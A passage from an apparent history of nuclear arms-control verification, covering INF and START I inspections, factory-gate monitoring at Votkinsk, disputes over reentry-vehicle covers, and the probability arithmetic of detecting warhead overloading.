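The United States had no organisation to do this work. In January 1988 Reagan ordered the Pentagon to create the On-Site Inspection Agency, which would inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors around American ones. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had wanted a larger role, but the disarmament agency had only 188 staff, and the job might take 400. The FBI chose the deputy director who handled counterintelligence at the new agency. The Soviet Union gave both inspection and escort duties to its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a new office in the defence ministry that also handled treaty messages.

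The agency's first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had been the US Army's attaché in Moscow. He started in February with about 40 people in a borrowed office in Washington. His teams would be unable to contact headquarters while on a Soviet base, so he interviewed every team chief himself and looked above all for good judgement.

Lajoie also had to prepare the 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe, which included missile bases, depots, training grounds and privately owned factories. From 7 April 1988 the agency held mock inspections at all of them. Americans played the Soviet inspectors, spoke Russian, and worked from the treaty's site diagrams. They usually went over each site twice. Two of Lajoie's colonels had advised him to postpone the exercise because several team members were unavailable, but he refused.

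During the rehearsals, base commanders first experienced how inspections would disrupt their work, and escorts practised moving a foreign team by air and road within the treaty's deadlines. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, one of the escorts, thought it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the Soviets arrived. The Soviet Union held mock inspections too.

Inspection equipment was further behind. The Office of Technology Assessment found that American agencies had sponsored little research into on-site inspection because decades of Soviet refusals had made them pessimistic about it. In late 1986 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, to build a full-scale model of a factory-gate monitoring post within three months. Some devices the treaty allowed were not ready until well after inspections began.

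### Inspecting the bases

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Each side declared the number, locations and dimensions of its missiles, launchers and related items. The Soviet Union listed 130 sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Beginning on 1 July, the two sides had 60 days to check these declarations through *baseline inspections*.

Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley led the first American team, which landed in Moscow on 1 July. After the required wait of at least four hours, he told his escorts he wanted to see the SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. They then had nine hours to get the team there. The base commander briefed the team on where everything was, and the inspection began at 4:01 the next morning. The treaty allowed 24 hours, but the team finished in about eight. Kelley and the senior Soviet escort signed a factual report in English and Russian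 listing what the inspectors had counted.

Inspectors could enter any building, vehicle or container on the site large enough to hold an item the treaty limited, and had no need to open anything smaller. This size rule protected many secrets without leaving room to hide a missile. The teams carried tape measures, scales, torches, compasses and two Polaroid cameras. If something looked wrong, they asked the escorts to explain it. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could note the matter in the report and have the escorts photograph it with the inspectors' camera. Their governments then decided whether to take it further.

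One such question arose at an Air Force base in Arizona, where Soviet inspectors noticed that some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the official photographs. According to Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who escorted many of these teams, the inspectors were concerned that the United States had more models of the missile than it had declared. He said there were no undeclared models, and the inspectors made no accusations.

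By the end of August the Americans had made 114 baseline inspections and the Soviets 31. The two sides had recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other limited items. As each base shut down, the other side could make a *closeout inspection* to confirm that the missiles were gone and crews had destroyed the launch structures.

*Short-notice inspections* allowed inspectors to return to a base, whether it was still active or had closed. They named the site only after landing, and the host again had nine hours to take them there. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Under this quota, most sites went unvisited in any given year, but the owner could not know in advance which ones.

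### Watching the missiles destroyed

Each side gave 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles at a designated site, and could not start until the other side's inspectors were present. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie recalled leading the American team that witnessed the first Soviet elimination, at the Kapustin Yar test range in the summer of 1988. He said his inspectors had complete access during their preliminary examination.

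The Soviets blew up most of their SS-20s and destroyed another 72 by launching them, which the treaty allowed during its first six months. The Americans fastened the motors of their Pershing ballistic missiles to test stands, burned out the fuel and crushed the casings. They cut up their cruise missiles. The treaty let the owner remove a missile's nuclear device and guidance equipment beforehand, so inspectors verified the destruction of the missile but not of its nuclear device.

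By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States destroyed 846, made up of 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 older Pershings. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, including all 654 of its SS-20s.

The American agency's director said in May 1991 that his inspectors had made more than 400 inspections and the Soviets more than 230. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces a later official count of 452 American inspections and 270 escorted foreign teams. Neither count divides the continuous watch at the two factories into separate visits.

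### The gates of Votkinsk

Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20 at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The same plant was still assembling the SS-25, a mobile ICBM that the treaty allowed. The Americans had to be sure that the Soviets were not sneaking an SS-20 out inside a slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012).

The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart because their first stages, sealed canisters and railcars were similar. The most useful difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the two-stage SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the three-stage SS-25. Inspectors therefore had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres, or about 7 per cent, inside a closed canister.

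The treaty let each side station up to 30 people outside one of the other's factories for as long as 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter and check what came out, but could not go in. The first Americans reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. Their full procedure for a railcar had four steps:

1. Measure the railcar. If it was too small to hold an SS-20, it could leave.
2. If it was large enough, check by measurement whether it held a missile.
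3. Pull the railcar through an X-ray machine called CargoScan, and measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage on the image.
4. Up to eight times a year, choose a missile, have the Soviets open the end of its canister, and look inside.

The openings were a deterrent, because the Soviets could not know which missile the inspectors would pick. The X-ray was supposed to check all of them, but it took much longer to install and was not ready until early 1990. Soviet officials then objected to its safety procedures and to how the Americans would store the images on tape. The objection about storage is understandable, since an X-ray may show more than the length of one stage.

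On 1 March 1990 a railcar came out of the Votkinsk plant with a missile on board. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander at the site, asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused. The railcar sat in a building in the American compound for more than a week. On 9 March the Soviets said they were taking it away. Peterson protested that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had the canister opened and looked inside. Two more railcars left that day without a scan. James Baker, the secretary of state, complained formally to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed to change the procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

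The Americans had therefore watched the gate for almost 21 months without the instrument they considered essential. They could still take measurements and open some missiles, and Harahan reports no SS-20 leaving the plant in that time. But they could not have ruled out that some missile they did not open was an SS-20.

In return, Soviet inspectors watched a factory at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. Hercules was still making other rocket motors there, and between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week. The company built a two-mile fence around the area, and staff and managers had security training before the inspectors arrived. The Soviets could inspect any vehicle carrying cargo at least as large as the Pershing II's first stage. They also had the right to install an X-ray machine but chose not to.

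### Neutrons at the missile bases

Watching the gate was not enough, because the Soviet Union had built its SS-20s before the inspectors came. It was also converting some SS-20 bases to hold SS-25s. An SS-25 on duty stayed in its sealed canister on a truck, and the Americans worried that some of those canisters might contain SS-20s.

Up to six times a year during the first three years, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the shelter roofs at a base for mobile ICBMs and bring out the missiles and launchers. The Soviets had six hours to comply. This helped satellites count the canisters but did not show what was in them.

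The negotiators chose to distinguish SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by measuring neutrons. The plutonium in a nuclear warhead constantly gives off fast neutrons, and some escape through the walls of the missile's canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the pattern of neutrons outside the canister should differ. Inspectors on a short-notice visit could measure that pattern without opening anything or learning how the warhead worked.

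In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s, so that later teams at converted bases could compare their readings with those from a known missile of each type. The treaty had granted the right to take such readings before the Americans had a suitable detector. Sandia led a year's work to finish one, and both the Soviet government and American export officials had to approve the detector.

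The method detected warheads but could not identify the type of missile, so an SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have looked much like an SS-25. Cheating this way would have given up two-thirds of the missile's firepower, but the Soviets could have put the warheads back later. The benchmark also had to come from a genuine SS-25. According to Heritage, American analysts had not been certain in 1987 that the SS-25 carried only one warhead, so the readings tested their own assumption as well as Soviet honesty.

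### Why a ban was easier to check than a cap

Heritage pointed out that the United States believed the Soviet Union had 440 SS-20 launchers, but that the true number might be 800. If so, a treaty that let each side keep half of its launchers would have left the Soviet Union with 400, when the Americans expected 220. To detect this, inspectors would have had to find and count launchers that moved around the country on trucks. If they saw one on a road, they could not have told whether it was legal without knowing where all the others were.

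Under a ban, a single SS-20 anywhere after the deadline would be a violation. The INF Treaty also prohibited producing and flight-testing these missiles, and required each side to stop training crews and to close the bases or convert them to other uses. A government could still hide some missiles, but it would have no legal missiles of the same kind to hide them among, and it would become less sure over time that the hidden ones worked. The hardest technical problem concerned the SS-25, because it looked like an SS-20 and the Soviets could legally keep building and deploying it.

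The ban also covered all ground-launched missiles within the range limits, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Inspectors at a closed base did not have to find out which kind a missile carried, because the missile was not allowed there either way.

But even under a ban, inspectors can miss missiles at places they cannot visit. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have SS-23s, a banned type that the Soviet Union had given them before it signed the treaty. American teams had inspected Soviet bases in two of those countries without finding the missiles, because they belonged to the local armies and were not at declared Soviet sites.

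### Why ICBM silos came later

The INF Treaty negotiations finished before those on START, the treaty to reduce strategic weapons, partly because Gorbachev separated them from the argument over missile defence. The two governments had not planned INF as a trial run for START. Talks on START were already well advanced in early 1988, and American officials told Congress that INF would be a precursor to it. The START negotiators closely followed the work at Votkinsk and Magna.

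The INF Treaty was also an easier place to begin. Most of what its inspectors saw was about to be scrapped, so the secrets they might learn would soon lose much of their value. ICBMs in silos would remain on duty for decades, and both countries relied on them to deter a nuclear attack. START would cap the warheads on those missiles, so inspectors would have to count the reentry vehicles on missiles that would then return to service. INF inspectors had not needed to do that, because every missile of a banned type had to be destroyed, however many warheads it carried.

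START kept some of the INF arrangements, including the monitoring at Votkinsk and the nine hours allowed for taking inspectors to a site, but counting warheads in silos was new. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, speaking for the On-Site Inspection Agency in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995), called it "probably the most intrusive thing we will do".

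## Counting warheads in silos under START I, 1991–2009

President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four became parties to the treaty in the Soviet Union's place, and it took effect on 5 December 1994.

Each side then had seven years to cut its forces to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The treaty allowed no more than 4,900 of those warheads on ballistic missiles, and no more than 154 heavy ICBMs carrying 1,540 warheads (U.S. State Department, *START Treaty*). The only heavy ICBM was the Soviet SS-18, which counted as ten warheads.

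### A number for every type of missile

The two sides agreed on a number of warheads for each existing type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as that many toward the limit of 6,000, however many it actually carried. A Minuteman III counted as three, so 100 of them would have used up 300 of the United States' 6,000 even if each had carried only one.

Inspectors therefore had to confirm only that a missile carried no more reentry vehicles than the number assigned to its type. A Minuteman III could carry one, two or three, but a fourth would have been a violation. The owner didn't have to report each change of load, and inspectors didn't have to establish the exact number on any missile. But the rule overstated the strength of a force that carried less than its full load, and it let the owner add warheads up to the full number at any time without telling anyone.

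START I treated silos in the same way. A new silo counted as holding a missile once its builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or a year after digging began if that came sooner. If a crew took the missile out and kept it at the base, it still counted as being in the silo. Emptying a silo did not lower the owner's total, so the owner had to destroy a silo to remove it from the count.

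For a new type of missile, the number was the most reentry vehicles it had ever carried in a flight test. The negotiators foresaw two ways around this. An owner might test a missile that went through the motions of releasing ten reentry vehicles but actually let go of only six. START I counted the empty motions too, so this missile would count as ten. An owner might also test a large missile with one small reentry vehicle and add more later. To prevent this, the treaty set a minimum for new single-warhead types, and for new types that used an existing design of front section with several warheads:

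minimum number = 40 per cent of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

Throw-weight is roughly the payload a missile can deliver. Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its designers have tested it with one reentry vehicle of 150 kilograms. Forty per cent of 2,000 is 800, and 800 ÷ 150 is 5.3, so every missile of that type would count as carrying at least five warheads.

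Either side could lower the number of warheads counted for each missile of some existing types, which arms controllers call downloading, but only by 1,250 warheads in total at any one time. The treaty tried to make it difficult to put the warheads back later. If the United States downloaded a Minuteman III, it had to destroy the platform that held its reentry vehicles and fit a new one. For other types, the owner had to replace the platform only if the number fell by more than two. ICBMs of the same type with different warhead numbers could not share a base, so inspectors knew before they arrived what limit applied to each type there.

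### Twelve kinds of inspection

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* reproduces the American government's commentary on the inspection rules. The treaty provided for twelve kinds of inspection, besides a permanent watch at factories that assembled mobile ICBMs. Seven took place at short notice:

| Inspection | What it checked | How often |
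|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | The numbers and types of weapons that each side declared at the start | From 45 to 165 days after the treaty took effect |
| Data update | Later declarations | 15 a year, including suspect-site inspections, and at most two at any one facility |
| Suspect-site | That listed plants were not secretly assembling mobile ICBMs | Within the same 15 |
| Reentry vehicle | That a missile carried no more reentry vehicles than its type's number | 10 a year, at most two at any one base |
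| New facility | The declaration for a newly opened site | Within 60 days of notice |
| Post-dispersal | That mobile missiles had returned to base after an exercise, or that the owner could account for them | Up to 40 per cent of the bases involved |
| Formerly declared facility | That closed sites had stayed closed | Three a year, at most two at any one facility |

The other five were scheduled visits. Inspectors could watch crews convert or destroy certain weapons, confirm that a site had closed, and attend three kinds of exhibition where the owner showed examples of its missiles and bombers. The exhibitions let inspectors check the declared dimensions and learn to recognise each type.

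The ten reentry vehicle inspections had to cover missiles on submarines, trucks and trains as well as in silos. A country that used all ten had to visit at least five bases. Inspectors would not visit most missiles in any given year, and their chance of catching a violation depended on how many missiles the other country had overloaded.

If inspectors chose a silo that the host said was empty, they could have the door opened and look inside. They could also use a satellite receiver to check the coordinates and confirm they were at the right silo, since silos look much alike from the ground.

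### Fifteen minutes at five metres

Annex 3 to the inspection rules, the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, had to prevent the host from removing extra reentry vehicles before the inspectors looked, while keeping secret parts of the missile hidden from them. The host could show the front section in the silo, near it, in a vehicle, or at a dedicated site.

The annex let inspectors watch the rim of the silo continuously from the moment the door opened, to guard against removal. Their viewing place had to be within 50 metres unless both sides agreed that a more distant one gave a better view. The host had to satisfy them that no vehicle or container entering or leaving the area held a reentry vehicle. Inspectors could look inside the crew's vehicles before and after the work. If the crew detached the front section inside the silo and lifted it out, up to two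 inspectors could look down the shaft for one minute to confirm that the whole section had been removed.

The crew could take off the shroud and cover the reentry vehicles out of the inspectors' sight, as long as the inspectors could make sure nobody carried any reentry vehicles away. At a separate site, for example, inspectors could watch or seal the exits. The inspectors then had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away, at a place the escort chose.

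The host could cover the platform and other equipment as well as the reentry vehicles. Inspectors could see the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones. The annex required that covers not "hamper" inspectors in confirming that the missile was within its limit, but it did not specify how closely a cover had to fit. If inspectors saw more objects than the limit allowed, the host had to show that the extra ones were not reentry vehicles.

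### Disputes over covers

The treaty created the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission to handle disagreements. Like the Standing Consultative Commission of the 1970s, it met in Geneva, and it could adjust technical procedures without formally amending the treaty. It recorded some settlements as joint statements. For others, each government made a matching statement of what it understood the other would do. Sometimes one government explained its position and declared the matter closed.

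#### Minuteman III and Peacekeeper

At Minuteman III inspections, American crews hung the front section inside a vehicle and put soft covers over the reentry vehicles. Flaps on the vehicle and a safety screen around the base of the front section blocked part of the view. Russian inspectors doubted that they could count the reentry vehicles properly. The United States thought its practice complied with the treaty, but it gradually offered more.

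By June 1997, American escorts were letting inspectors look through view ports in the flaps and lifting parts of the screen so that inspectors could see the whole length of the front section. If a team asked, escorts also loosened the cords on the covers so that the cloth draped over the reentry vehicles and showed their rough size and shape. Inspectors could then see that the covers were not hanging over empty space. The American delegation said these steps should fully resolve Russian concerns.

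Russia also objected to how crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base had presented the front section of a Peacekeeper, a larger silo-based American ICBM, in April 1997. The United States gave its treaty partners a photograph of the arrangement and promised to keep presenting the missile that way. Later inspectors can use a photograph to notice changes, but it doesn't help much if the original arrangement hid something.

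#### Twelve objects on an SS-18

The front section of the silo-based SS-18 carried twelve objects, although the missile counted as ten warheads. Russia said the other two, which were shorter and narrower, were not reentry vehicles. According to the U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), Russia had already acknowledged in general that its escorts must prove such claims to the inspectors' satisfaction. In the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*, the parties agreed in September 1995 that the host could use a radiation detector to show that an object was not nuclear, though inspectors could not insist on a measurement.

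Under START I, a reentry vehicle counted as a warhead even if it contained no nuclear weapon. A lack of radiation was therefore not enough to prove that an object was not a reentry vehicle, according to the American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXV* (2003) records Russia's statement in August 2003 that it had no non-nuclear warheads on its SS-18s and did not plan to have any. If this was true, an object on an SS-18 that gave off no radiation could not be a warhead.

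The statement also set out how Russian escorts would present the missile. Inspectors would first look at the front section for ten minutes, with all twelve objects in place. After they left the room, the crew would move the two extra objects to a stand. The inspectors would then return for five minutes to check that these were the same two objects. The two viewings would use up the 15 minutes that Annex 3 allowed. The crew would then take the two objects to a pad about 50 metres from the building, away from the ten real warheads, for the radiation measurement.

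On the inspection report form, inspectors had to answer yes or no to whether the missile held more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it. Under the 2003 arrangement, they would instead write an asterisk and explain in a note that they had seen twelve objects, two of which had proved to be non-nuclear.

#### Indirect confirmation

The commission used the asterisk again for two missiles that were not based in silos but came under the same annex. The Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged* cites Russian press reports from August 1998 that Moscow had accused the United States of not allowing complete inspections of the Trident II, a submarine missile. American crews put a hard cover over its front section. In February 2005 the United States gave the Russians a demonstration at its submarine base in Georgia, and in November the U.S. Department of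 Defense's *Unclassified Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2005) recorded a settlement. At each inspection, base staff would measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor while inspectors watched. If the result was within three centimetres of the benchmark, 23 or 24 centimetres depending on the configuration, inspectors would record that they had "indirectly confirmed" that the missile had no more than eight reentry vehicles.

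Settling the American complaint about the Russian SS-25, the single-warhead mobile missile, took even more elaborate measures. Russia held a demonstration in February 2006, at which inspectors measured the cover that its crews used. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXX* (2007), later inspectors would repeat four of those measurements, including the 229-centimetre length, and each had to be within 5 per cent of the original. The escorts would thread a wire cable through the cover's rear frame so that nobody could take the frame apart, and tie a cord to one of its spokes. Inspectors would seal the cable and the cord, watch the seals on the cord during the 15-minute viewing, and check all the seals afterwards. If everything matched, they would again report indirect confirmation.

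Inspectors checked the cover on these missiles. They could confirm that it was the same size and in the same position as the one in the demonstration, and that nobody had altered it since they sealed it. They then had to infer that it hid no extra reentry vehicle, and that inference depended on the demonstration having been fair. This was weaker evidence than a direct count, but a cheating owner would have had to fit the extra warhead under a cover of known size that the other side's inspectors checked with their own seals.

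The 2007 arrangement included a trial. The governments' statements would come into force 30 days after the first inspection under the new procedure, unless the United States complained in that time that its inspectors still could not confirm the number.

### Other complaints and the final record

Some of the commission's work had no military importance. The first stage of the old Minuteman I was the same size as those of the Minuteman II and III, so the Air Force put decals on the motors to help inspectors tell them apart. Russia still maintained that a Minuteman I was a Minuteman III. Only 26 Minuteman I first stages were left, and the United States pointed out that the treaty did not limit the number of either missile outside its silo.

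Russia had a more substantial complaint about five silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The United States had converted them from launching ICBMs to launching missile defence interceptors, which Russia considered contrary to the treaty. The United States disagreed, but New START later banned further conversions of this kind.

In the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005), the United States admitted to occasional errors in carrying out its arms control agreements but maintained that it fully complied with START I. It said most of its partners' questions concerned procedure and some had been under discussion since 1995. It hosted 30 START inspections in each of 2002 and 2003. The annual quotas in the table total 28, so its partners seem to have used most of theirs, though the 30 may include visits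 outside the quotas.

*Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) reported the State Department's finding, after the treaty expired, that Russia had kept within the central limits for all 15 years, although some issues on both sides remained unresolved. Rose Gottemoeller, the assistant secretary responsible for verification, described these as minor technical matters and said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating the treaty. Her account is hard to reconcile with the Russian press reports of 1998, or with a Russian government report of August 2010, which said that several American practices had breached the treaty or left Russian concerns unanswered. But the disputes over reentry vehicles concerned whether inspectors could see enough to confirm how many a missile carried, and none of the commission's published statements on them reports a missile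 carrying more than the treaty allowed.

### How to destroy a silo

Silos were one of the few things that the two sides could destroy under START I without inspectors having any right to attend. *START I*, an American legal analysis of the treaty, explains that satellites could see the work well enough. The rules were mostly designed to help them:

1. The owner gave 30 days' notice, and moved all missiles and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away from the silo.
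2. A crew opened or removed the door, which started a period of 180 days in which to finish the job.
3. The crew got rid of the door, then destroyed the structure at the top of the silo and the upper part of the shaft. It could dig these out to a depth of at least eight metres or blow them up to a depth of at least six.
4. The crew could fill the remaining shaft up to the bottom of the hole, and smooth the sides of the hole for safety.
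5. The hole stayed open for another 90 days after the work ended. The owner could then fill it with earth.

Eight metres would be a third of the shaft at Delta-09, the South Dakota silo whose tube is about 24 metres deep. The silo counted as a deployed missile until the crew completed the third step, which gave the owner a reason to finish the work. The 90-day wait was half as long as the one under the 1974 SALT procedures.

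Mobile launchers needed inspectors because a truck is much easier to repair than a silo. After cutting up SS-23 launchers under the INF Treaty, the Soviets had welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. START I therefore required the owner to shorten the chassis by at least 0.78 metres and forbade anyone to reattach the pieces.

The procedure for silos did not require the owner to destroy the silo's missile or its warheads. The owner could store the missile, because the treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles for silos. A stored missile mattered little without a silo to fire it from, but the owner could also keep the warheads for other missiles.

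#### Ukraine and Kazakhstan

The largest test of these rules came outside Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up, Kazakhstan had 104 silos with SS-18s, and Ukraine had 130 with SS-19s and 46 with SS-24s. The Ukrainian silos were in the missile fields around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, which had been the hard case under SALT II. Both countries agreed to give up their nuclear weapons, and the warheads went to Russia. Crews destroyed the silos, finishing with Ukraine's last SS-24 silo in October 2001.

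The SS-24s were a special case because the Soviet Union had also put this type on trains. If a missile type had a mobile version, START I required its owner to destroy the missiles as well as the launchers. In December 2000, after what the Ukrainian delegation called lengthy and intensive negotiations, the commission agreed to let Ukraine destroy its SS-24s in phases.

Steven Steiner, the American representative on the commission, told senators in October 1998 that the four former Soviet states had "verifiably eliminated" 290 ICBM launchers. They had 1,577 deployed missiles and bombers left, which put them below the final limit of 1,600 more than three years ahead of schedule. Their warhead count of 7,540 was still well above the final limit of 6,000 but already under the interim limit of 7,950 that would apply from December 1999.

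### Making an SS-18 silo too small

In January 1993 Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed a second treaty, START II, which would have banned all ICBMs with more than one warhead. Russia would have had to give up every SS-18. New silos are expensive, so the treaty allowed Russia to keep up to 90 of the SS-18 silos for smaller missiles with one warhead each. If Russia first reduced its heavy missiles to the 154 that START I allowed, it would then have to destroy the other 64 silos.

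The United States wanted to ensure that Russia could not put SS-18s back in the silos it kept. Russian crews would have had to pour five metres of concrete into the bottom of each silo and fix a steel ring near the top with an opening no wider than 2.9 metres, too narrow for the three-metre-wide SS-18. A crew could later cut out the ring, but the shaft would still be five metres too shallow, and breaking up that much concrete at the bottom of a silo would take a long time. American inspectors would have had the right to watch the concrete go in, or to measure the depth of the silo before and after.

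This would have partly addressed Senator Jackson's old worry about the Soviet control silos, because the conversion would have made one kind of cheating slow and easy to spot.

START II never took effect. The US Senate approved it in 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and only on the condition that the United States keep to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

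### A treaty without inspections

By then the two countries had signed a much simpler agreement, the Moscow Treaty of 24 May 2002, in which each undertook to reduce its operationally deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The treaty had no inspections or data exchanges of its own and relied on those of START I. Officials in the George W. Bush administration repeatedly said they trusted Russia to make the reductions. But according to the Arms Control Association, the State Department's verification bureau judged that nobody could effectively verify the treaty without START I's measures.

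Even with those measures, verification would have been imperfect, because the Moscow Treaty limited the warheads actually on duty, whereas a START inspection showed only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number for its type. If Russia said it had taken half the warheads off a group of missiles, START inspectors had no right to the exact count needed to confirm it.

START I was also due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. Russia had hoped that two bodies created alongside the Moscow Treaty would settle the remaining disagreements, but their working groups on offensive weapons stopped meeting after January 2005, according to the Arms Control Association's *ReSTART*. The Bush administration seemed reluctant to negotiate, considering this kind of arms control outdated after the Cold War. In 2006 the two governments began to discuss START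 I's expiry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011), but they did not have a replacement ready in time.

START I expired on 5 December 2009, ending the right of the United States and Russia to inspect each other's missiles. Gottemoeller, quoted in Bronk (2010), wrote in 2010 that for the first time in more than 20 years, the United States could not conduct nuclear arms inspections inside Russia. The United States could still count Russian silos by satellite, but no American could look at what was on the missiles inside. The two presidents signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. The first American team under the new treaty reached Russia on 13 April 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011), just over 16 months after the old inspections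 had ended.

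## How likely a few inspections are to catch cheating

START I allowed ten reentry vehicle inspections a year, and New START allowed up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed missiles or bombers. Gottemoeller explained in *New START* that inspectors at a missile base would choose one deployed missile and count its reentry vehicles. Ten checks a year work fairly well against a country that overloads missiles and leaves them that way, but badly against one that reloads its whole force within weeks.

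### Overloading missiles and leaving them

Suppose an owner secretly overloads a share *f* of its missiles for a whole year. An inspector who picks one missile at random misses the cheating with probability 1 − *f*. Ten random picks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^10, so the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^10

If the owner overloads 10 per cent of the missiles, the chance of escaping detection is 90 per cent after one check, 81 per cent after two and 35 per cent after ten. Ten checks therefore give inspectors a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. That chance falls to 40 per cent if the owner overloads only 5 per cent of the missiles, and rises to 89 per cent if the owner overloads 20 per cent.

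Senator Kit Bond (2010), in *New START Treaty*, a speech against ratification, objected that ten inspections would sample only 2 to 3 per cent of the Russian force. The Federation of American Scientists replied, in *Responding to Senator Bond on New START*, that the chance of catching cheating depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the fraction of the force checked. The arithmetic supports this. If 10 missiles out of 100 carry too many warheads, inspecting ten at random has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If 1,000 out of 10,000 do, the chance is 65 per cent. Likewise, if a tenth of the AI chips in a large data centre were in violation, checking ten at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of including one of them.

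In his speech, Bond gave the example of a missile that Russia would deploy with one warhead after testing it with six. To add 400 warheads, a violation big enough to matter, Russia would have to put five more on each of 80 missiles. Those 80 would be 20 per cent of a force of 400 missiles, so ten random checks in the first year would have an 89 per cent chance of exposing the violation.

Bond's other objection was stronger. Under New START, two missiles of the same type could carry different numbers of warheads. A missile with more than its declared number would not prove that Russia had passed 1,550 in total, and Russia could call it a mistake in the paperwork. The U.S. Senate report on the treaty agreed that a single discrepancy of this kind would be weak evidence of systematic cheating, and that several would be more convincing. If a government needs two discrepancies before it will act,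 the odds in the first year are much worse, but they improve as the checks add up:

| Share of missiles overloaded | At least one found in 1 year | At least two found in 1 year | At least one found in 3 years | At least two found in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 79% | 45% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 96% | 82% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | over 99% | 99% |

Clean results are also evidence about the extent of cheating. If more than 26 per cent of the missiles were overloaded, ten clean checks in a row would happen less than one time in 20. Thirty clean checks in a row would be similarly unlikely if more than about 10 per cent were overloaded. The Senate report similarly concluded, without using the formula, that a few years of clean inspections should give good confidence that there was no significant cheating.

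All these figures assume that inspectors choose at random, count correctly, and can reach every missile. Missiles in silos are easier to reach than those on submarines or trucks, which may be away when inspectors arrive. But inspectors had to divide their ten visits among silos, mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. If only four visits went to silo bases and the owner overloaded 10 per cent of the silo-based missiles and nothing else, the chance of discovery in a year would be 34 per cent rather than 65 per cent.

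In the Senate debate of December 2010 (Congressional Record, 2010), one senator argued that the treaty needed more inspections because cheating matters more as arsenals shrink, when the same number of hidden warheads makes up a larger share of the total. The senator was right that this cheating matters more in a smaller arsenal, but it is also easier to find there. If 40 missiles were overloaded, ten checks would have a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one in a force of 1,000, and a 65 per cent chance in a force of 400.

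### Reloading a whole force in weeks

The Federation also told Bond that if Russia tried to load many warheads quickly, American satellites would see it. Edenburn and Trost, two analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, had already worked out how many satellite pictures it might take to detect this in *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (2000). They were concerned with a gap in the START II timetable. At Helsinki in 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed that by the end of 2003 they would deactivate the missiles START II would abolish, by removing their warheads or in some other agreed way. They would not have to destroy the missiles until the end of 2007. During those four years, crews could have put as many as 2,518 warheads back on silo-based missiles in the two countries. START II would have allowed each side 3,000 to 3,500 warheads in all.

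START II never took effect, so the gap never opened, but the study's arithmetic is still useful. Edenburn and Trost assumed that Russian crews would reload the 154 SS-18s at a rate of eight a day, spending twelve hours on each. The whole force would then be ready in 154 ÷ 8 = 19.25 days. They found that ten warhead inspections a year would have a little under a 25 per cent chance of discovering the reloading before then.

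A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. Let λ be the rate of inspections, 10/365 a day, and let *T* be the 19.25 days that the reloading takes. The average number of inspections in that time is λ*T*, or 0.53, so quite often there would be none at all. An inspection on the first day would find almost every missile still empty, and one on the last day would find almost every missile reloaded. On average an inspection has a one in two chance of picking a reloaded missile, which makes the expected number of successful inspections λ*T*/2, or 0.26. If inspections come at random times, the chance of at least one success is:

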